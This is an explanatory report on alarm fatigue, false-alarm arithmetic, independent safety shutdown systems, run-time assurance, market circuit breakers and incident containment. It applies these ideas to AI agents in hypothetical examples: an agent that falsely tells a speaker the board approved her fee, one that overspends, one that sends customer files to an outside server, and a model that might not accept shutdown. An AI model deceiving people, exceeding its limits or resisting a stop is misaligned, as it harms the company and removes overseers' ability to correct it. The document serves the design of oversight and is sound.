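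Axelsson made this calculation in 2000 for a small office network that produced a million log records a day and had two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a program that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only 2% of alarms would be real. When he compared published tests with this target, the programs that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best of those that looked for known attacks came close, although he doubted that the test traffic was realistic enough for the results to be conclusive. Those programs are outdated, but the calculation applies to any monitor that looks for rare events.

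Research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson relied on this research because he found no experiments on how computer security staff respond to false alarms.

### Alarm floods

On 24 July 1994 explosions and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms in the five hours before, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guide from HSE, the British safety regulator. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the control screens gave no overview of the process, that the number of alarms made the operators less effective, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

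Five years later EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, published limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The limit is an average of one every ten minutes in normal running, and ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Above 100 in ten minutes, EEMUA expects operators to stop using the alarm system. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of this guidance.

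The limit of ten has some experimental support. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports that researchers filmed operators dealing with upsets in a simulator and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds to handle. Other research suggests that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, which raises the figure to about a minute per alarm. An operator who gets ten alarms in ten minutes therefore has no time to spare.

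Few plants stayed within the limits. Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the limit for normal running, but none stayed within the limit for upsets in every ten-minute period, and 24 had at least one such period with more than 100 alarms. The companies tended to supply data from their better consoles, so typical performance was probably worse. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation.

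On 20 September 2022, a similar flood of alarms preceded a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that one console received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before and just after the fire started, with up to 281 in ten minutes. In the early evening, naphtha, a flammable liquid, began flowing into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm, which had high priority and its own colour on the screen, sounded at 6:10 p.m. About 50 more alarms arrived over the next seven minutes before an operator radioed colleagues outside. The fire at 6:46 p.m. killed two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey.

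The operators also had a clue to where the liquid was coming from, because the most frequent alarm of the evening was for high flow from another unit into the drum. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. At 6:30 p.m. one alarm sounded 22 times in a minute. Six alarms made up nearly half of all those in the last hour and a quarter, so simple changes could have prevented many of them. One such change is a deadband, which stops an alarm from resetting until the measurement has moved well clear of the limit. If a tank's alarm sounds at 80% full and resets only below 75%, a level that wavers around 80% sets it off once instead of dozens of times.

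The refinery's monthly statistics had given little warning, because the console met industry targets in most months of 2022. Industry guidance allows a console to be in flood, meaning more than ten alarms in ten minutes, for up to 1% of a month. That is about seven hours, which could all fall on one operator's shift. CSB recommended limits for individual floods. According to a later CSB summary, the refinery now tracks and reviews ten-minute periods with too many alarms.

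Under HSE's guide, every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Information that needs no response can go in a log. This rule is easy to apply when engineers add an alarm, but it doesn't prevent alarm floods, because a single process upset can set off hundreds of alarms that are each useful on an ordinary day.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people to stop noticing or responding to alarms after hearing too many that don't matter. It became a public issue in the US in 2010, when newspapers reported the death of a hospital patient whose monitor had repeatedly sounded for a low heart rate, though none of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing it.

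Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients' monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurses with research training then checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled abnormal heart rhythms against the stored recordings and judged 88.8% to be false. Ordinary movement, such as brushing teeth, could trigger a false alarm.

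That 88.8% is the share of alarms that were false, not the false alarm rate. A monitor that checks a patient's heartbeat 100,000 times a day can have a tiny false alarm rate even when nearly all its alarms are false. Alarms can also be correct but useless. Drew and colleagues confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, but 93% of the episodes ended too soon to need treatment.

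Other hospitals report different counts, partly because researchers differ in what they count. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its units. In a children's unit, staff recorded 2,176 alarms in a week. Of these, 68% were false, and staff had caused another 26% while handling patients or equipment. Only about 5% led to a change in treatment. Responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, according to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*.

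Nurses are usually right to ignore these alarms. If they were told to pay more attention to them, they would have less time for patients, so hospitals need to reduce the number of alarms while keeping those that signal real problems.

### Screening in layers

Drew and colleagues' checking method suggests one way to filter out false alarms. When a heart trace appeared to show that a patient's heart had stopped, the nurses looked at the blood pressure recorded at the same moment. If the pressure was normal, the heart was still beating and the alarm was false. A monitor could make the same comparison before sounding an alarm. In general, a simple first check can screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a slower or more resource-intensive second check, so that only cases that fail both reach a person.

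At the company with a million agent actions a day, the first check sends about 1,010 of them to the second. If the second check confirms 95% of the harmful actions it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones, people get about nine real alarms and ten false ones a day. If the first check costs a hundredth of a cent per action and the second costs ten cents, together they cost about $200 a day. Running only the second check, on every action, would cost $100,000 a day and produce 10,000 false alarms.

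| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, of ten | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check clears 99% of false alarms | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Second check clears 90% of false alarms | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| First check flags 1% of harmless actions and 99% of harmful ones; second clears 99% of false alarms | 9.4 | 100 | 9% |

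The third row shows the risk of using two checks that make the same mistakes. Both may flag an unusual but harmless command, so the second check could do much worse on the cases it receives than on a random sample. The second check also never receives harmful actions that the first one misses. Setting the first check to flag more actions, as in the last row, catches some of these but gives the second check ten times as many cases to examine.

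Another option is to wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for intrusion alarms, because acting on every signal takes a lot of resources and ignoring them all makes the monitor useless. If the million agent actions come from 10,000 tasks of 100 actions each, about 950 harmless tasks a day set off at least one alarm, but only about 46 set off two or more. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but a task that looks odd once will often look odd again. Waiting also fails if a single harmful action can do the damage.

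### Error budgets

Engineers at large computer services reduce alarms by deciding in advance how much failure is acceptable. Suppose a service's reliability target, or service level objective (SLO), is that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends calling an engineer only when failures are using up a significant part of that budget.

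Google calculates that sounding an alarm whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes could produce 144 alarms a day while the service still met its reliability target, because ten minutes at that rate uses only 0.02% of the failures allowed in a month.

The burn rate measures how quickly failures use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. Using 2% of it in one hour takes a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4, which for this service means that 1.44% of requests fail. If the service receives a million requests an hour, its budget allows 720,000 failures in 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, it would have 14,400 failures an hour and use up the budget in 50 hours, which is urgent enough to wake someone. The alarm also comes quickly in a total outage, because the average failure rate over the past hour passes 1.44% in about 52 seconds.

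Google adds a second condition, that the burn rate over the last five minutes must also be above 14.4. The alarm then stops soon after the problem does, instead of sounding for most of another hour. For slower losses, using 5% of the budget in six hours (a burn rate of 6) still triggers a call to an engineer, while using 10% in three days only creates a task for the next working day. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation for a commercial monitoring product, uses the same figures for its one-hour and six-hour alarms.

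The method needs plenty of traffic. At ten requests an hour, the same service is allowed only seven failures in 30 days, so one failed request uses about 14% of the budget and immediately triggers an alert to an engineer. Google suggests sending artificial requests or monitoring several small services together, though both can hide a failure that affects real users.

Error budgets also assume that failures are roughly interchangeable and that some are acceptable. These assumptions are reasonable for slow web pages and for an AI agent's failed commands, but a single break-in can do more harm than any number of failed commands. If the company in the example allowed ten harmful actions in every million, its agents would be exactly on budget every day and would never trigger an alarm.

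### Time to detect

Time to detect is the interval between the start of an incident and the moment a person or monitor recognises it. For computer intrusions, security firms call it dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in the 2025 cases of Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days, and intruders using one malicious program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, they can no longer find out how it got in.

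Mandiant (2026) attributes the longer median dwell time to a group of intruders who hide in equipment such as routers, which usually lacks monitoring. But the median can also rise when detection improves, because dwell time covers only intrusions that are eventually found, and a company that gets better at finding old ones adds long times to its record. Victims' own organisations noticed the intrusion first in 52% of cases that year, up from 43%.

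Averages are even harder to interpret. A security team might have ten incidents in a year and detect nine after an hour each and the tenth after 400 days. The mean time to detect is 40 days, which is far from the actual time for any of them. If the team halves the time for the nine, the mean hardly changes. If no long intrusion comes to light the next year, the mean drops to an hour without the team changing anything. The median is an hour in both years, so it doesn't reflect the 400-day intrusion, which mattered most.

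Repair times have the same problem. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage lasted more than five and a half hours, and its December outage lasted about 25 minutes. The average, about three hours, is not close to either duration and is a poor guide to how long the next outage will last. With so few incidents, listing every duration and looking closely at the longest is more informative.

Harm that develops quickly has to be detected quickly. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group, which may then encrypt the victim's files for ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, which would give them many more urgent alarms. A person working at the refinery operators' pace of 49 seconds per alarm would still be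 handling the first alert when the second group arrived, so some monitors have to act without waiting for a person.

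## Independent safeguards that can override a system

A monitor that acts without waiting for a person must be able to overrule whatever is running the system. Engineers usually give this power to a separate device that is much simpler than the main controller. They can test a simple device thoroughly, and a fault in the controller is less likely to disable a device that shares none of its parts. The device can be simple because it only has to recognise one dangerous condition and respond in one prearranged way.

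### A chemical plant's shutdown system

Take a vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. On an ordinary day a control computer holds the pressure near 10 bar by adjusting the flow of one chemical, the feed. The vessel might burst above 20 bar, so the plant also has a safety function that stops the feed at 15. AIChE (2015), the American chemical engineers' institute, lists three components in each such function: a sensor, a logic solver and a final control element, which here is a valve. They work like this:

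1. A pressure sensor, separate from the one the control computer uses, measures the pressure in the vessel.
2. The logic solver, a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with 15 bar.
3. If the pressure has reached 15 bar, the logic solver cuts the power to the valve on the feed pipe and a spring pushes it shut. A power cut has the same effect.
4. The valve stays shut until somebody has checked the vessel and resets the system.
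5. Once a year, technicians simulate high pressure and check that the valve closes.

Emerson, which sells this equipment, describes the safety system as separate from the one that controls the process. This separation matters when the control system is wrong. At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a shutdown system that relied on its readings would have received the same false information.

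The yearly test is necessary because the valve is almost always open. A valve that has rusted open looks the same as a working one until someone tries to close it.

### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and the technicians test every T hours, repairing whatever they find. Just after a test the chance that the function has failed is zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λT. A demand can come at any time, so the average probability of failure on demand is halfway between zero and λT:

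λT / 2

With one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the average probability that the function fails on demand is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is about one demand in 230. If the pressure reaches 15 bar once every ten years, an unprotected surge can be expected about once in 2,300 years.

Real components vary widely around that rate. A worked example in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses 0.5 hidden failures per million hours for a pressure sensor, about 0.02 for the three modules of the logic solver together and 2.1 for the valve assembly. If a yearly test finds every hidden failure, these rates give a failure probability of about 0.011. The valve accounts for 80% of it, so a better logic solver would hardly reduce it.

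*Safety*, a 2025 Automation.com article, suggests that a typical test finds only 50 to 95% of the dangerous faults in a valve. Any fault the test can't find remains until somebody replaces the part. Suppose the test in the first example finds 70% of faults and the equipment stays in service for ten years. The average becomes 0.7 × 0.0044 + 0.3 × 0.044, or about 0.016, nearly four times the original figure. Testing every month would still leave it above 0.013, because the test would miss the same faults each time.

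### Two channels with a shared cause

A plant that needs a lower figure can install a second complete channel, with its own sensor, logic solver and valve, so that either one can stop the feed. If the channels fail independently, the chance that both have failed t hours after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year, or about 0.000026 (one demand in 39,000). Squaring the single-channel average of 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low because both channels are most likely to have failed just before the test.

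The channels are rarely that independent. The same batch of sensors may have the same defect, one blocked pipe may feed both, or one technician may miscalibrate the two on the same afternoon. Engineers handle this by splitting the failure rate in two. exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, gives a simplified formula in which the independent failures contribute as above and the shared ones behave like a single channel. If 10% of failures share a cause, the result is

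(0.9λT)² / 3 + 0.1λT / 2 ≈ 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

| Arrangement, tested yearly | Average probability of failure on demand | Fails on about one demand in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 230 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.000026 | 39,000 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 0.00046 | 2,200 |
| Three channels, 10% shared | 0.00044 | 2,300 |
| Two channels, 2% shared | 0.00011 | 8,900 |

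Because the two channels share a tenth of their failures, the pair is about 18 times as likely to fail as a calculation that assumes independence suggests. Adding a third channel of the same kind would help very little, while cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 2% would make the pair a quarter as likely to fail. The plant's money is better spent on making the second channel different, with a sensor that works on another principle, a separate connection to the vessel and a different technician to test it.

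Data sheets don't give the shared fraction, and engineers tend to underestimate it. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, says that many plants assume 1 to 5% when they follow good practice, and warns that the true figure can be much higher when they don't. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) based their fractions on operating experience and added a checklist for each type of equipment, which provides a better starting point than assuming a round number.

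A second channel also doubles the number of unnecessary shutdowns. In the 61508 Association's example, failures in the safe direction total about 7.8 per million hours. If each one closed the valve, a single function would shut the plant unnecessarily about once in 15 years, and a site with 100 such functions would have about seven unnecessary shutdowns a year. Many plants therefore fit three sensors and act when any two agree, so that one faulty sensor cannot stop the plant or prevent a necessary shutdown.

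### Run-time assurance

Stopping the feed with a shutdown valve is nearly always safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so whatever overrides the pilot or autopilot must be able to fly for a while. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which can be a person, an autopilot or a neural network that nobody has been able to verify. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the primary controller's commands. If those commands would put the aircraft in an unsafe state, a switch hands control to a simpler backup that engineers trust.

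The hardest part is deciding where the boundary lies. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states that the backup can keep safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no braking can save it. A car moving at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is safe at distance d only if

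v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another two metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking 42 metres from the wall to prevent a collision rather than only detect it.

For a car approaching a wall, engineers can work out the whole boundary in advance. For more complicated machines they often can't, so the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state, many times a second, and checks that it ends somewhere safe. A car can end at rest, while an aircraft might end up circling at a safe height. The prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

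The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it pairs a subsystem built for performance, which may contain neural networks, with a simpler one that engineers develop meticulously using conservative methods. The simpler subsystem takes over before the system leaves its "recovery region", the states from which that subsystem can always keep the system safe. Only the simpler subsystem and the switch between the two have to be trustworthy.

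The backup controller may also be too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with a check during operation. The switch accepts a new command only if it has a backup plan that it has just checked and found safe, starting from the state the command would lead to. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the check and its model of how an F-16 flies, rather than on the controllers. If the real aircraft behaves differently enough from the model, the check's proof of safety no longer applies.

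Each software update puts the old evidence in a safety case in doubt, and run-time assurance eases this problem. Engineers can replace the primary controller without reverifying the monitor and backup, provided the aircraft still flies the same way. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions too complex to verify. Its monitor disengages the complex function and starts a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious and want run-time assurance to add to confidence in the primary controller. They say engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

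### Ground-collision avoidance on fighters

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he couldn't respond. At about the third shout, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

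With Auto GCAS, the pilot is the primary controller. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the Air Force's earlier warning systems as insufficient, partly because false alarms can erode pilots' trust. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing crashes third among their principles, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

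The engineers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and used these flights to estimate when an automatic recovery stops feeling like a nuisance. The system has to act between that moment and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground. This interval is called the "nuisance budget". Test pilots said they came to trust the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

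Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same count. The company helped develop the system and has an interest in the number, although a save like the one in Arizona is hard to dispute. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the rule for failure-free tests, that supports a claim of fewer than one failure in about 560 activations, if the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Lyons and colleagues treat that figure as a design estimate based on past accidents.

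There is much less evidence about unnecessary activations. A writer for Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, recalls nuisance alarms from the F-16's older system, which could only give warnings. Lockheed Martin reports how many saves Auto GCAS has made, but not how many unnecessary pull-ups. Even 100 unnecessary pull-ups for each aircraft saved might be acceptable, because each one usually wastes only a few seconds, while a pilot can die if the system fails to pull up when it should.

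Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. The US Navy evidently thinks the benefits outweigh this risk. According to a September 2026 Aviation Week report, the Navy is about to fit the system to two of its own jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

### Limits and halts in financial markets

A trading program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, so US brokers have to check each order before it reaches an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. A broker's system must reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. For example, if a customer with a limit of $5 million tries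 to buy 50,000 shares at $200, the system must reject the order because it totals $10 million. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, which in effect ended the practice of letting some customers send orders through a broker's connection without any check by the broker.

The check is simple because it doesn't assess whether the trade is a good idea. It works only if someone sets sensible limits and applies them to every path by which orders leave the firm. The rule was already in force in 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital flooded the market with orders.

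Brokers and exchanges also have kill switches, which block a firm's new orders and cancel those still waiting. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever its program bought.

US exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening and to bring in buyers. However, traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the index toward the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

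The strongest case for halts comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. As the price of a heavily traded stock-index future collapsed, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. A joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, some of them to a penny.

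China's experience was the opposite. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Both thresholds were reached on the first day. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days of trading. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even when traders behave rationally. In its model, a halt rule narrows the day's price range but makes prices more volatile, and it raises the chance of reaching the threshold once prices get close.

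In March 2020, US stock trading halted on four days after the index fell 7%. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so it fell further after three halts and partly recovered after one. It never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Closing prices can't settle whether that is right, since nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. The group also wasn't fully independent, because some of its members run the halts. The evidence as a whole suggests that a brief, unexpected pause can help when automated selling outpaces buying. A threshold that traders can anticipate is riskier, particularly if another lies just beyond it.

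### An AI agent with an office task

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to organise a conference for 200 people with a budget of €40,000. It can send email, edit files on a shared drive, browse the web and pay by card. The agent is the primary controller, and the company wants a simple guard that can overrule it.

Some of the boundaries are easy to write down. The guard keeps a running total of spending and refuses any payment that would take it over €40,000, much as a broker's system does. It lets the agent delete files only in the conference folder, and keeps every deleted file for 30 days. It allows network connections only to listed addresses. A short program can enforce each of these limits without any information about why the agent wants to act, and the company can test it thoroughly. The program has to run outside the agent's control, for instance at the card issuer or in the network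 equipment. An instruction not to overspend is useful, but it isn't a second channel, because whatever makes the agent misjudge the task may also make it misread the instruction.

Even these limits exclude only states that break a rule. Suppose the agent pays a €36,000 non-refundable deposit for a hall. It is within budget but can no longer afford to feed anyone. Like the car two feet from the wall, it has broken no limit but has no acceptable way forward. Designers of driverless cars have a similar problem. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters mainly check for dangers such as collisions, and the framework adds a check on whether a command leaves enough budget to finish the trip. The company could similarly reserve €12,000 for catering, but somebody would have to think of that beforehand, whereas an F-16's designers need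 to foresee only one kind of ending and can use physics to predict how the aircraft would reach it.

Other boundaries can't be written down in this way. Suppose the agent emails a speaker to say that the company's board has approved her fee, when the board hasn't discussed it. The address is on the list and the message contains no confidential file. Nothing in the text distinguishes it from a true message, so a guard would have to check it against what the board decided. The guard would also have to detect messages that mislead without containing a false statement, such as one that tells a sponsor that the hall has 300 seats but omits that only 200 people are coming.

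The company could have a person approve every email. If the agent sends 400 emails and each takes a minute to check, the job would take nearly seven hours, and by the second hour the person would probably be approving emails without reading them. A second AI model could check the emails instead. It might catch many misleading ones, but engineers could not test it completely, as they can a simple device, and it might make the same mistakes as the agent.

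A more modest guard would limit the harm a wrong message can do, without checking whether the message is true. A simple program can't tell whether the board approved a fee, but it can recognise an email to more than 20 people or one with a contract attached, and hold it for a person to read. It can also delay all other outgoing mail by ten minutes so that someone can recall a message. The email to the speaker would still go out, since it has one recipient and no attachment. The agent has no authority to sign contracts, so the company could reduce the damage by telling speakers that no fee is binding until they receive a signed one.

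## Containing an incident: safe states, stopping and restarting

Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone knows its cause. A shutdown valve does this automatically, but in most incidents people have to decide what to stop. Stopping a system only helps if it has a safe state, a condition that people can put it in and keep it in without causing harm.

Stopping a train brings it close to an ideal safe state. The driver brakes, the signals behind hold other trains back, and everyone can wait for hours. But a stationary train is not safe from every hazard, so a train on fire in a tunnel should usually keep going until it is outside. Stopping can also endanger other people, as when a driverless car halts in a traffic lane.

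An aircraft in flight has no lasting safe state, because it can circle only until its fuel runs low. Its safe state is on the ground, and it has to stay within reach of a place to land. Regulators therefore limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from an airport it could reach on one engine.

A nuclear reactor is harder still. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. A standard approximation for a reactor that has run for T seconds at full power P<sub>0</sub> is

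P(t) / P<sub>0</sub> = 0.0622 [t<sup>−0.2</sup> − (T + t)<sup>−0.2</sup>]

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown. After a year of running, this gives about 1% of full power an hour after shutdown, 0.4% after a day and 0.1% after a month. The larger reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat. A day after shutdown, such a reactor still gives off enough heat to boil away about 17 tonnes of water an hour.

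On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its three running reactors shut down as designed. They still needed cooling, which diesel generators powered until a tsunami flooded the generators about 50 minutes after the earthquake. The operators had lost the means of keeping the shut-down reactors safe, and all three cores melted over the next few days.

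Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to move a million customer records to a new database. The agent copies each record and then deletes the original, and somebody halts it at record 600,000. The website still reads from the old database, so 60% of customers can't log in. Restoring last night's backup would bring their accounts back but lose today's orders. The agent should have copied everything, checked the copy, switched the website over and only then deleted the originals, because a halt at almost any point would then have left a complete database in service. If the shop suspects the agent itself, it can't rely on the agent to finish or reverse the move before stopping, so a separate program has to do it, much as a backup controller takes over an aircraft.

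### Who can order a stop

Large computer services borrowed much of their incident organisation from Californian firefighters, who developed the Incident Command System in the 1970s after several agencies had struggled to fight the same fires together. Staff first give the incident a severity level, which determines who gets woken up and what they may do. A payments company might use these:

| Level | Example | Response |
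|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments go to the wrong accounts | The engineer on duty stops all payments, and a commander takes over within five minutes |
| 2 | One payment in 20 fails | Engineers start work at once, day or night |
| 3 | Monthly statements are a day late | Someone fixes it in working hours |

When staff are unsure, they should choose the more serious level, since lowering it later costs little.

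One person, the incident commander, sets priorities and tracks what everyone is doing, but doesn't make repairs. Only the repair team changes the system, so that two engineers don't unknowingly work against each other. Someone else tells customers and managers what is happening, so they don't interrupt the repair.

The company also has to agree in advance who may stop the system and when. Engineers will lose time if they have to find a director at night to approve a stop, and they will hesitate if they expect blame for a false alarm. Rehearsals test whether the arrangements work, and can reveal, for example, that the only person who knows the kill switch password is away.

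Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models requires them to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft published the 37-page document in September 2026 and intends to use it in developing models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

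A rule that models must accept shutdown protects people only if the model follows it. Someone who can cut off the model's network access or computing power can stop it whether or not it complies, and that ability matters most when the model has stopped following rules. Neither the draft rule nor Nadella's demand ensures that stopping is safe, since a model stopped "mid-task" could be processing record 600,000. US guidance also covers shutting agents down.

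### Rollback, revocation and isolation

Suppose an agent with access to a company's cloud account has started sending customer files to an outside server. The company has three main ways to contain it:

| Action | What it does | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Cuts the agent's machine off from the network | Files already sent, or jobs the agent has scheduled on other machines |
| Revocation | Cancels the agent's passwords and keys | Copies already made, or new accounts the agent has created |
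| Rollback | Returns software, settings or data to an earlier version | Emails, payments and trades, which other people have already received |

Each of these measures can also do damage. Isolation may cut off the engineers who were watching the machine remotely. Revoking a key stops every other program that uses it, while sessions already open may continue until they expire. Rolling back data erases legitimate work done since the backup, and can destroy the evidence investigators need unless somebody copies it first. Isolation is usually the best first step, because it doesn't require anyone to know which keys the agent holds or which version was the last good one.

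### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost control of its order router for about 45 minutes. The router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The failure cost the company more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

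Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that morning. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the part that counted the shares a customer had already received, and they didn't retest the rest of the function. If switched on again, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

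From 27 July technicians installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight didn't require anyone to check the installation. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August an internal system began sending emails to staff containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them.

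When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to any system that could block an order, and the monitoring screen didn't display it or raise an alarm. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and incoming orders set off Power Peg on those servers too.

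Rolling back Knight's new code assumed that the earlier version was safe, but that version was never meant to receive orders with the reused flag. The new code was a natural suspect because the trouble started on the day it went live, but Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

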